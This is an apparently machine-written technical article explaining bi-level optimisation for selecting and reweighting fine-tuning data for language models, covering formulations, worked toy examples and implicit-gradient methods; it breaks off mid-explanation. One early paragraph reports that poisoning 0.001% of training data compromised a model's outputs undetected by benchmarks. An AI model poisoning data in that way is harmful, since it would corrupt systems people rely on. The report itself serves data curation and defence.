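# Bi-level optimisation for choosing language model fine-tuning data

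## Fine-tuning data and the idea of a two-level problem

Bi-level data selection is a family of methods for choosing the examples on which to fine-tune a language model. The developer has a large collection of examples of mixed quality and a small set they trust, and looks for the training data that will give the model the lowest error on the trusted set. This involves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The outer problem is choosing the data, and the inner problem is training the model on each choice. An economist first described problems with this structure in the 1930s, and machine-learning researchers applied the idea to mislabelled images in the 2010s. Most of the work on language models dates from 2023 or later.

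### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Pre-training on a very large body of general text supplies most of the model's knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, continues training on a much smaller collection of prompts, each paired with a response the model should learn to produce.

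Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of data selection for this stage, set out the usual recipe. A template joins prompt and response into one text, a tokenizer converts the text into a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the loss counts only the tokens of the response. If the response begins at token $m$, the loss on the example is

$$\ell(\theta; x) = -\sum_{j=m}^{n} \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}; \theta),$$

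where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each term is a penalty for one token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The loss therefore measures imitation. It falls as the model comes closer to reproducing the response, and it does so whether the response is helpful, mistaken or dangerous. Any judgement about quality has to enter through the choice of examples.

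Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla \ell$, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved. At step $t$ the training program draws a batch of $B$ examples, averages their gradients and moves every parameter a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t),$$

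with $\ell_i$ the loss on example $i$ and $\eta$ the step size. An example acts on the model only through its gradient. Two examples whose gradients point the same way push the model in the same direction, and two with opposite gradients work against each other. Much of data selection rests on this fact.

Training every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. For example, a 3,000 by 3,000 parameter matrix holds nine million numbers. A LoRA of rank 8 adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 3,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 3,000. Training then adjusts only the 48,000 numbers in the thin matrices, about 0.5% as many as in the original. This saving is especially useful for data selection, because several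 methods need a separate gradient for each example or a second copy of the trained parts.

Many papers call a model's parameters its weights, but a data weight is a number that sets how much an example, or a whole source of examples, counts in the training loss.

### Why the choice of examples matters

Fine-tuning is one of the main stages at which developers try to align a model's behaviour with what they intend. Qin and colleagues argue that training on all available data may be neither optimal nor practical, and describe filters that screen out mismatched, incorrect and harmful responses. Faults in the data can also be too rare to show up in ordinary evaluation. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites a study in which poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data reliably compromised a model's outputs while its scores on standard benchmarks held up. Fine-tuning on new material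 can also weaken a model's existing safety behaviour.

Filtering data requires someone to define a bad example in advance. Often a developer cannot do that in general terms but can collect a few hundred examples of the behaviour they want. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) includes a small experiment in using preferred examples to weight training data. It uses HelpSteer, a collection of prompts with responses of varying quality. Responses with an average score of at least 2.5 form a high-quality set, and those scoring 2 or less form a low-quality set. The researchers fine-tune a three-billion-parameter Llama model on both sets, using LoRA of rank 8, and measure the outer loss on high-quality responses only. The method should use that loss to determine which set to weight more heavily. This is an easy case because the researchers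 defined the sets themselves and know which one should receive more weight. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the trusted examples are instead a separate safe set, which guides the selection of medical data for fine-tuning an already aligned model.

The trusted examples are the target set, which papers also call the validation, reference, meta or safe set. The training set is the pool of candidate examples the method chooses from. Both must be kept separate from the test set, which is used only to judge the finished model. The target set cannot replace the test set, even though a validation set gives a fairly reliable check in ordinary machine learning. A method that adjusts thousands of data weights against two hundred target examples can find weights that suit those examples by luck, so a low target loss is partly a product of the search.

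### Leaders and followers

The mathematical idea comes from situations in which one party moves first and must anticipate how another will respond. The lecture notes *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) use road tolls as an example. In a toy version, a bridge saves each of 1,000 daily drivers €4 in time and fuel compared with a free detour, and the operator collects €2,000 a day from a €2 toll. An operator who treated the traffic as fixed would expect €5,000 from a €5 toll but would collect nothing, because every driver would take the detour. To set the toll well, the operator has to work out the drivers' best route at each possible price and then compare revenues, which gives a best toll of just under €4.

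In data selection, the data weights correspond to the toll, training corresponds to the drivers' choice of route, and the loss on the target set corresponds to revenue. To judge a set of data weights, one has to know what model they would produce, which can't be learned by inspecting the weights or testing the current model.

At a toll of exactly €4, the drivers are indifferent, so the operator might collect €4,000 or nothing. An optimistic version of the problem assumes that ties favour the leader, and a pessimistic version assumes the reverse. Salas shows that this choice can determine whether a solution exists. Ties could also arise in training, because many settings of a large model may fit the same data equally well.

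Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader and the follower in 1934 by modifying a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In Cournot's model, two firms sell the same product, the price falls as their total output rises, and each firm chooses its output as the best response to the other's. Stackelberg supposed that one firm, the leader, knew how the other would react and could plan around it. In the version that Salas works through, with equal costs and a price that falls linearly with output, the leader produces 50% more than in Cournot's model and the follower 25% less. The leader's profit rises by 12.5% and the follower's falls by 44%. The follower still takes the leader's output as given, so the leader's advantage comes entirely from anticipating the follower's response.

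The subject returned in the 1970s. *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes early models by Jerome Bracken and James McGill for defence, production and marketing, in which a firm or agency plans against the best replies of its competitors or opponents. Later uses need no opponent, and Salas notes that one can read a bi-level problem as the leader's problem alone, with the follower serving only as a model of how the world will react. That reading fits data selection best, since a training run has no interests of its own and the developer can try to predict how it will respond to the data.

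Prediction takes a lot of computation, though. Pujara and Sinha (2025) point out in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* that the nesting often makes the leader's feasible region non-convex and breaks it into pieces. Even when every function is linear, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all cases. For a language model, solving the inner problem even once requires a complete fine-tuning run, so practical methods use approximations.

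### From hyperparameters to example weights

In machine learning, researchers first met the two-level problem when tuning hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training starts, such as the step size or the number of layers. The developer picks values, trains the model, checks the error on held-out data and tries again. Trial and error is good enough for two or three settings but unworkable for thousands, so researchers turned to gradients. They computed how the held-out error would change if each hyperparameter changed slightly, then adjusted all the hyperparameters together. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) reports doing this for thousands of hyperparameters at once.

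A natural extension is to give every training example its own weight and treat the weights as hyperparameters. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, included an experiment on data cleaning, and *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) describes a version in detail. The researchers corrupt half of the training labels in a set of handwritten digit images, then train a simple classifier on it. The inner problem fits the classifier's 7,850 parameters in 100 gradient steps, and the outer problem tunes 5,000 example weights to lower the error on a cleanly labelled validation set. An example whose weight ends up close to zero counts as corrupted. This experiment has all the parts of bi-level data selection, but its model is several hundred thousand times smaller than a three-billion-parameter language model.

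Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, made the idea affordable for deep networks. They started from the same nested problem, judged that its two loops would cost too much, and replaced full training with a look one step ahead. Give each example $i$ in the current batch a provisional weight $\epsilon_i$ and imagine a single gradient step:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i \epsilon_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

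Then ask how the loss on the clean set, $L_{\text{target}}$, would change as $\epsilon_i$ rises from zero. By the chain rule the answer is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}(\hat\theta)}{\partial \epsilon_i}\bigg|_{\epsilon = 0} = -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

If the example's gradient points the same way as the clean set's, their dot product is positive and giving the example more weight lowers the clean loss, so the method gives it a weight proportional to the product. If the two gradients conflict, the example gets zero weight. The method then scales the weights in the batch to sum to one and takes the real training step. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

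Any method of this kind has to show how much its learned weights add over a simpler substitute, and in Ren and colleagues' tests with noisy labels the answer varied with the data. In one test, 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, were wrong at random, and 1,000 clean images served as the target set. Ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy, or 78.7% after extra fine-tuning on the clean images, while learned weights reached 86.9%. Training on the clean images alone gave only 46.6%, so the small trusted set could not replace the large one. But random example weights, followed by the same fine-tuning, reached 86.5%, so almost all of the gain on this test came from having uneven weights of any kind. Ren and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect, in which the randomness kept the network from memorising wrong labels. Learned weights had a clearer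 lead over random ones on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes (61.3% against 58.5%). The method also identified bad examples. In another test, where the wrong labels all named a single class, most mislabelled images received a weight of zero.

In the single-class test, cutting the clean set to 15 images lowered performance by about two percentage points, and using more than 100 gave no further gain. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the clean images did as well only when there were around 1,000 of them. A target set used this way mainly guides the weighting of the rest of the data, and a developer with plenty of trusted examples may do as well by training on them.

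*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) changed the outer problem to learning a rule that turns an example's loss into its weight. Earlier rules were written by hand and contradicted each other. Some gave high-loss examples more weight, because a high loss suggests a neglected example when some classes are rare, while others gave them less, because it suggests a mistake when labels are noisy. *Meta-Weight-Net* uses a small clean set to train a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which takes in a loss and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The network's size does not grow with the training set. However, two examples with the same loss always get the same weight. This is tolerable for mislabelled images, but in text, a fluent harmful answer and a fluent helpful one may well have similar losses, and a rule based only on loss cannot separate them.

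### Selecting, reweighting and mixing

Researchers first applied these ideas to language models by weighting whole data sources rather than individual examples. In 2023 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, with DoReMi, and Simin Fan and colleagues, with DoGE, each used a small proxy model to set the share of each source in a pre-training corpus. DoGE did this by bi-level optimisation. Wu also describes a bi-level algorithm by Pan and colleagues that scales to models of more than 20 billion parameters. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds on that work for fine-tuning on conversations, while *BLADE* (2026) chooses individual examples during training. Such methods are still a minority. Wu finds some form of data selection in the technical reports of all eleven foundation models in the survey's table, but calls selection by explicit optimisation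 relatively scarce in language model research.

The literature uses three words for what the outer problem may control. Selecting means keeping or dropping each example, reweighting means letting each example count for more or less, and mixing means setting the share of each source. Wu treats selection as a hard version of reweighting, since an example with weight zero is an example left out. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, a software framework that supports all three, make the relation exact. Write the training loss as

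$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

The problem is called reweighting if the weights can take any non-negative value, and selection if every $w_i$ must be 0 or 1. In mixing, all examples from one source share a weight. If source $k$ has $n_k$ examples and makes up a share $p_k$ of the training, each of its examples has weight $w_i = p_k / n_k$. For example, if training is split equally between a source of 900 forum answers and a source of 100 expert answers, each expert answer counts nine times as much as each forum answer.

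One formula covers selection, reweighting and mixing, but they differ in how much computation they need and how finely they can choose data. Training skips the examples that selection drops, whereas reweighting must compute at least the loss of every example, even those with weights near zero. Mixing learns far fewer numbers, perhaps a dozen shares instead of a hundred thousand weights, but it cannot favour good examples over bad ones from the same source. Many methods combine these approaches. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, for instance, learns continuous weights, which are easier to optimise, and then keeps the top share of candidates by weight.

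## Writing data selection as a two-level problem

Selecting, reweighting and mixing all use the same weighted training loss, and the two-level problem adds a criterion for choosing the weights. Suppose the pool holds $N$ candidate examples with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$, and let $L_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ be the average loss on the target set. The problem is then

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(w) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \ell_i(\theta),$$

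where $\arg\min$ stands for the parameter settings that make the loss as low as possible, and $\mathcal{W}$ for the weights the developer allows. The right-hand part is the inner problem, with $\theta^*(w)$ as the trained model, and the left-hand part is the outer problem. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, state the problem in this form for pairs of questions and responses, with a target set much smaller than the pool.

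The formula leaves several decisions open, such as what the target loss measures, which pieces of data get weights and how long the inner training lasts. These decisions affect both which data is selected and how much compute the method needs.

### A problem with two examples

A model with a single parameter $t$ and two training examples, A and B, is small enough to solve by hand. Let the losses be

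$$\ell_A(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)^2, \qquad \ell_B(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t+1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{target}}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-0.6)^2.$$

Example A pulls $t$ towards 1, B pulls it towards −1, and the target loss is lowest at 0.6. Give A the weight $w$ and B the weight $1-w$. The slope of the weighted training loss is $w(t-1) + (1-w)(t+1) = t - (2w-1)$, which is zero at $t^*(w) = 2w-1$. Putting this into the target loss gives the outer loss as a function of the weight alone:

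$$F(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2w - 1.6)^2 = 2(w-0.8)^2.$$

| Training data | Weight on A | Trained $t$ | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0 | −1 | 1.28 |
| A and B equally | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Best weighting | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The best hard selection keeps only A and leaves a target loss of 0.08. The best weighting reduces the loss to zero by putting a fifth of the weight on B, because A alone pulls $t$ too far. B helps here even though it is much worse than A to train on by itself, so the value of an example depends on what else is in the training set.

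### Why exhaustive search fails

A developer can try every subset of a two-example pool, but this quickly becomes impractical as the pool grows. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that a pool of $n$ examples gives $2^n$ possible training sets. Twenty examples give about a million, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Fixing the subset size helps little, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten examples from a hundred. Each candidate subset also needs its own fine-tuning run, as Chen, Yang and Wu (2026) point out in *One Algorithm, Two Goals*. Bi-level problems are NP-hard in general, and choosing the best subset is NP-hard even for linear models.

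One shortcut is to build the subset greedily. *Probabilistic Bilevel Coreset Selection* (Zhou, Pi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that starts from a few random examples and repeatedly adds the one that looks most helpful. It never removes an example, so a bad start can skew every later choice. In the two-example problem, a greedy search that started with B would add A and finish at 0.18, missing the better subset that contains only A.

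Most bi-level methods instead relax the problem by letting weights take values between 0 and 1. A small change in a weight then makes a small change in the trained model, and the target loss has a slope with respect to each weight, called the outer gradient. In the example it is $4(w-0.8)$, or −1.2 at equal weights, so raising the weight on A lowers the target loss. The method finds this without trying any other subset. For a language model, the outer gradient is hard to compute, and the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

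### What the outer loss measures

The most direct outer loss is the loss on examples of the task the developer cares about. Engstrom and colleagues use this loss to select instruction data for two benchmarks, with a few sample questions from each. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader target for pre-training data. It holds out part of the original collection and looks for data weights that make the model improve faster on that part. This method needs no specially trusted examples, but the developer cannot use it to select for behaviour that is rare in the collection.

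A safety-minded developer can use the loss on safe responses, as Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) do in *SEAL*. The outer loss then contains no measure of the new task, which enters only through the inner training. Chen and colleagues put both concerns into the outer loss by adding two terms,

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{prior}}(\theta),$$

where the first measures performance on the new task, the second measures the loss of existing abilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They estimate the second term without the original pre-training data, by a form of self-distillation, in which the model's own predictions serve as the standard to preserve. Suppose that in the two-example problem the model starts at $t = 0$ and its old abilities have loss $t^2/2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best compromise is $t = 0.4$, and the best weight on A falls from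 0.8 to 0.7. The choice of $\lambda$ is a judgement about priorities that the optimisation cannot make.

The outer objective can also be a reward. In *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026), a student model learns from a teacher's predictions, and the method weights the training to maximise the student's reward afterwards. A reward may be closer to what the developer wants than the probability of particular target responses.

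A lower validation loss does not always mean a better model. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), the learned weights gave the lowest average validation loss of the schemes compared for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but did not consistently give the best results on downstream tasks. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a form of equal weighting did better on average. The paper attributes this to differences between the validation data and the tasks. Solving the outer problem more accurately would not have removed those differences, because it would only have minimised the validation loss more closely.

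A single target may also cover abilities that need different data. For models that handle both images and text, *SkillRater* (2026) trains a separate scorer for each of three abilities, because a single scorer forces trade-offs between them.

### What carries a weight

The coarsest unit is the source. *ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns one sampling weight for each dataset and tests the method on small problems with known answers, using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. In one test, the training data consist of 1,000 clean examples and 9,000 whose responses are only a full stop. The target set contains clean examples, and the method moves nearly all the weight to the clean source. In another, the training data are half Chinese and half English while the target set is 60% Chinese, and the learned weights come close to 6:4. These conditions are favourable because the method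 has only two weights to learn in each test and 1,000 target examples to learn them from.

When each dialogue example has its own weight, it makes sense to treat a whole conversation as one example, since a clarifying question may look unhelpful until a later turn. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* gives each conversation one weight in a mixture of real and machine-generated dialogues. The learned weights both favoured generated conversations that resembled the real ones and reduced the influence of some poor real ones, which a single weight for each source could not have done.

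Even a single question-response pair can be too large a unit to weight. Xiao and colleagues observe that giving a pair a low weight because its response is bad also discards the question, which narrows the range of questions the model sees. They keep such questions, have the current model write new responses, and weight those responses separately.

The token is the finest unit in common use. *BLADE* selects tokens by excluding the unselected ones from the loss. The unselected tokens stay in the text, so the model can still use them as context for later tokens. Distillation methods also use token weights. *MetaOPD* (2026) trains a network to weight a teacher's guidance on each token the student generates, and judges the weights by the student's validation loss after a trial update. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* also allows negative weights, which push the student away from the teacher's prediction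 on a token. Finer units let a method keep the useful part of a flawed example, but the method must then determine many more weights from the same small target set.

### Free weights or a scoring network

The simplest way to represent the weights is to store one adjustable number for each example, as Shen and colleagues do. This places no restriction on the weights, and 100,000 extra numbers take up almost no memory compared with a model with billions of parameters. However, this method provides no way to weight an example that was not in the pool, and it can fit chance features of the target set. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted 270,679 counts, one for each candidate, using only a handful of target examples, and saw signs of overfitting.

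A scoring network takes an example as input and outputs its score, so the outer problem becomes training the network. Its scores can depend on the text itself, whereas Meta-Weight-Net takes only an example's loss as input. Calian and colleagues use a transformer with 50 million parameters. In a small demonstration, they replace varying fractions of the tokens in clean text with random ones, and the learned scores increasingly track the amount of corruption. Once trained, the network can score any amount of new data.

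This approach requires more computation at the start. Training the scorer, with eight language models of 400 million parameters each in the inner problem, takes about 58% of the computation needed to train one billion-parameter model. Calian and colleagues argue that later training runs can reuse the scorer, which spreads this computation across them. *BLISS* (2025) reduces the computation by pairing a small scoring model with a proxy model, then applying the trained scorer to the full training set. For one fine-tuning run on a fixed pool, free weights are usually easier. A scorer makes more sense when new data keep arriving, provided they resemble the data it was trained on.

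### Softmax weights and fixed budgets

If the weights could be any non-negative numbers, the formal problem would have a useless solution. With every weight set to zero, the training loss would be zero for every model, so every model would solve the inner problem, including the one that does best on the target set. In the two-example problem, giving both A and B zero weight would allow $t = 0.6$ and a target loss of zero without selecting any data. The scale of the weights is also arbitrary, because doubling all of them does not change which models minimise the training loss.

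A softmax removes both problems. It turns unrestricted numbers $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_N$ into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\omega_j}}.$$

In the example, $w = 0.8$ requires $\omega_A$ to exceed $\omega_B$ by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Some methods apply the softmax within each training batch, which avoids summing over the whole pool. An example's weight then depends partly on the other examples in its batch, and a mediocre example can receive most of the weight if the others are worse.

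Softmax weights can pile up on a few examples. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* reports a run of SEAL in which the top 5% of candidates received 42% of the total weight. With so little left for the others, the order among them becomes unreliable, which matters if the developer plans to keep a large share of the pool. The paper's remedy is to add an entropy term to the outer loss,

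$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log w_i,$$

which is lowest when all the weights are equal. In the same setting, the share of the top 5% fell to 13%. The effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, rose from 21% to 78% of the pool. This quantity equals $N$ for equal weights and 1 when a single example has all the weight. A low value means that training depends on few examples, and the theory in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* gives a weaker guarantee as it falls. But spreading the weights has a price. In the two-example problem, an entropy term with $\lambda = 0.47$ moves the best weight on A from 0.8 to about 0.7, and the target loss rises from 0 to 0.02.

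A fixed budget more directly limits how much weight can concentrate on a few examples. *BLADE* restricts each weight to between 0 and 1 and requires the weights to sum to a set fraction of the number of examples in the pool. With a 10% budget and 1,000 examples, the weights sum to 100, so at least 100 examples must have positive weight. The developer must choose the fraction in advance, whereas a softmax doesn't fix the number of influential examples.

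### How far to train the inner model

The formal statement assumes that training reaches a minimum and that the data weights determine which one. *Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that if there are several minima, the outer loss is well defined only once a rule selects one, such as choosing the minimum closest to the starting point.

This is a serious difficulty for large models. Suppose that one setting of the model fits every training example with zero loss, an assumption called interpolation. That setting minimises the weighted loss whatever the weights are. Changing an example's weight from 0.9 to 0.1 then doesn't change the set of inner solutions, although setting it to zero may enlarge the set. Xiao and colleagues adopt this assumption and allow weights of exactly zero. They prove that, if some but not all of the pool is compatible with the target, every best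 solution puts all its weight on useful examples, meaning those that some model with the lowest target loss fits perfectly. Intermediate weights matter in the two-example problem because no value of $t$ fits both A and B, so interpolation does not hold.

The alternative is to define the inner problem as a particular training run. Engstrom and colleagues fix the starting model, the order of the data and the number of steps, so each choice of data produces exactly one model. Such a run is also closer to ordinary fine-tuning, which usually stops after a few passes through the data.

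The number of steps can change the best weights. Start the two-example problem at $t = 0$ and use a step size of 0.1. After $T$ steps of gradient descent,

$$t_T = (2w-1)(1 - 0.9^T).$$

With five steps, $t$ cannot go beyond 0.41, so it is best to put all the weight on A. The best weight on A is 0.96 for ten steps, 0.84 for 20 and 0.80 for 50. Each weight is right for a final training run of the same length. If the developer learns the weight 0.96 from ten-step runs and then trains to convergence, $t$ ends at 0.92 and the target loss is about 0.05.

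Das and colleagues show that looking only one step ahead can fail more badly. Their example also has one parameter and two quadratic training losses, but the target loss is identical to the first training loss, so the first source should get all the weight. They start the model far away, on the side where the second loss is steeper. Training on the second source reduces the target loss faster at first, so the method drives the weight on the first source to zero. Looking further ahead corrects this. They also show that for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere, the best number of inner steps between weight updates grows with the total training budget.

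Language models do not have such losses, and the practical evidence is less clear. Calian and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight inner steps and found that two worked about as well as four or eight. All four are short compared with a full training run, so looking much further ahead could still help.

### From soft weights to a hard selection

Developers often want to end up with a list of examples to keep, which any ordinary fine-tuning program can use. Shen and colleagues learn softmax weights, rank the pool by weight and keep the top share. Calian and colleagues draw more examples than they need for each batch and use their scorer to drop the lowest-scoring ones. In both cases, the final training weights the remaining examples equally, so the model differs from the one whose target loss the method optimised.

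The relaxed problem's optimum is at least as good as the original's, because every subset corresponds to an allowed weighting. Rounding the weights can lose that advantage. When the target is 0.6, the best weight on A is 0.8, and keeping the higher-ranked half of the data gives A alone, which is the best subset. When the target is 0.2, the best weight is 0.6. The ranking is the same, but A alone now has a target loss of 0.32, while keeping both examples gives 0.02, so the ranking isn't enough to determine how many examples to keep. *Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical Priors* (2026) criticises the usual rounding rules more generally, as heuristics with no principled way to relate the quality of the subset to that of the continuous solution.

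Zhou and colleagues avoid rounding weights by learning a probability of keeping each example. They sample a subset, train on it, and adjust the probabilities to reduce the expected loss. A probability of 0.8 is different from a weight of 0.8. If a method trained on A alone with probability 0.8 and on B alone otherwise, the expected target loss in the original problem would be 0.32. The best probabilities are 1 for A and 0 for B, which recovers the best subset. Zhou and colleagues likewise find that most learned probabilities end up near 0 or 1. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that when probabilities do not end up near 0 or 1, good probabilities do not guarantee that any one sampled subset will be good.

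Another option is to let examples repeat. Engstrom and colleagues track how many copies of each example the training set contains. They use the outer gradient to decide whether each count should rise or fall, then change a random share of the counts by one. In the two-example problem with one copy of B, the target loss is 0.18 with one copy of A, 0.036 with two, 0.005 with three, and zero with four. Whole-number counts can therefore reproduce a weighting that no subset without repeats can match, but they make the training set larger.

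*BLADE* makes a hard selection at every update, giving full weight to the highest-scoring tokens in a batch and none to the rest. The weights need no rounding at the end, and the selection can change as the model does. Changing selections can also act like soft weights over time. Suppose a program takes small training steps on A whenever $t$ is below 0.6 and on B whenever it is above. Near 0.6, a step on B moves $t$ four times as far as a step on A, so $t$ stays there when the program trains on A about four times as often. Each step uses only one example, but over many steps A gets about 80% of the weight.

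## Solving it by differentiating through training

In the two-example problem, the outer gradient came from an explicit formula for the target loss as a function of the weight. Nobody can write down such a formula for a language model, so the gradient has to come from the training process. The implicit gradient uses only the end point of training, while unrolling works backwards through the training steps. Both involve second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large models, and much of the research in this area aims to reduce that computation.

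### The implicit gradient

When training reaches a minimum, the slope of the weighted training loss is zero in every direction:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta^*) = 0.$$

Suppose that the weight $w_i$ rises slightly. This adds a little of $\nabla \ell_i$ to the slope, and the parameters must move until the total is zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian,

$$H = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \nabla^2 \ell_j(\theta^*),$$

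a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each slope changes as each parameter moves. The two effects cancel when

$$\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) + H \, \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w_i} = 0.$$

If $H$ has an inverse, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the minimum does move in this way. Solving for the movement and multiplying by the gradient of the target loss gives the outer gradient:

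$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

In the two-example problem with $w = 0.5$, training ends at $t = 0$. There the target loss has slope −0.6, A's loss has slope −1, B's has slope 1, and the Hessian is 1. The formula gives a gradient of −0.6 for A's weight and 0.6 for B's. Raising $w$ raises A's weight and lowers B's by the same amount, so the outer gradient is $-0.6 - 0.6 = -1.2$, as before.

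The one-step rule of Ren and colleagues has the same form, with the step size in place of $H^{-1}$. It compares each example's gradient with the target gradient directly, whereas the implicit gradient first corrects for curvature. This correction can change whether an example appears helpful or harmful. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 for the first and 1 for the second. If the target gradient is (1, −1) and an example's gradient is (3, 1), their dot product is 2, so the one-step rule gives the example more weight. The corrected product is $3/10 - 1 = -0.7$, so more weight on the example would raise the target loss after full training. The benefit from the first parameter is small because high curvature limits how far that parameter moves.

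The formula is exact only at a well-behaved minimum. Engstrom and colleagues note that it gives accurate estimates for strongly convex losses but has no guarantee for large neural networks. If the trained model interpolates the data, fitting every example with zero loss, then every $\nabla \ell_i$ is zero at $\theta^*$. The right-hand side of the formula is then also zero, provided that $H$ is invertible, so the formula cannot distinguish good examples from bad ones. In practice, researchers stop the inner training early and apply the formula to a model that has not converged.

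### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. For a billion parameters that is $10^{18}$ entries, which take two million terabytes to store at two bytes each. Even with LoRA, the Hessian for ten million trainable parameters would take 200 terabytes. Inverting the matrix directly is also infeasible, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters, as Choe, Mehta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical*.

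Fortunately, the outer gradient does not require the whole inverse. It requires one vector $z$ that satisfies

$$H z = \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta^*).$$

Each example's entry in the outer gradient is then $-z \cdot \nabla \ell_i$. Several methods find $z$ using only Hessian-vector products, which multiply $H$ by a chosen vector without storing $H$. The product is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the parameters move along that vector. According to *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023), modern software computes this product in time proportional to the number of parameters.

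Conjugate gradients is a standard method for such equations. It starts from a guess, uses a Hessian-vector product to measure the remaining error, and chooses each new direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. The Neumann series instead writes the inverse as a sum,

$$H^{-1} = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha H)^k,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a small positive number, and keeps only the first few terms. In the two-example problem with $\alpha = 0.5$, one term gives an outer gradient of −0.6, two give −0.9 and three give −1.05, approaching −1.2. With $\alpha = 2.5$ the series fails. Its first three estimates are −3, 1.5 and −5.25, and they keep growing.

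*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) chose the Neumann series because earlier work had found it a stable alternative to conjugate gradients in neural networks. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* considers both methods potentially unstable and instead approximates the Hessian from a small sample of its columns. Choe and colleagues add that the Hessian is usually estimated from a small batch of data, so noise enters every Hessian-vector product and can bias the result. These products also take too much memory for larger models, and the standard tools for distributed training handle only first derivatives efficiently.

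Choe and colleagues' method, SAMA, replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, so $z$ becomes the target gradient. This discards the curvature correction, and the two-parameter example shows that doing so can give an example's effect the wrong sign. However, in a regression problem with a known solution, Choe and colleagues found the approximation accurate enough to reach good outer solutions, even though the true inverse Hessian was not the identity.

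SAMA does correct for the optimiser. Most language models train with Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, whereas earlier implicit methods assumed plain gradient descent. SAMA multiplies the target gradient by the rate at which Adam's step responds to a change in the gradient. This takes one number per parameter, and the result is a direction $v$. The method then measures each example's loss after a small move along $v$ and after the same move in the opposite direction:

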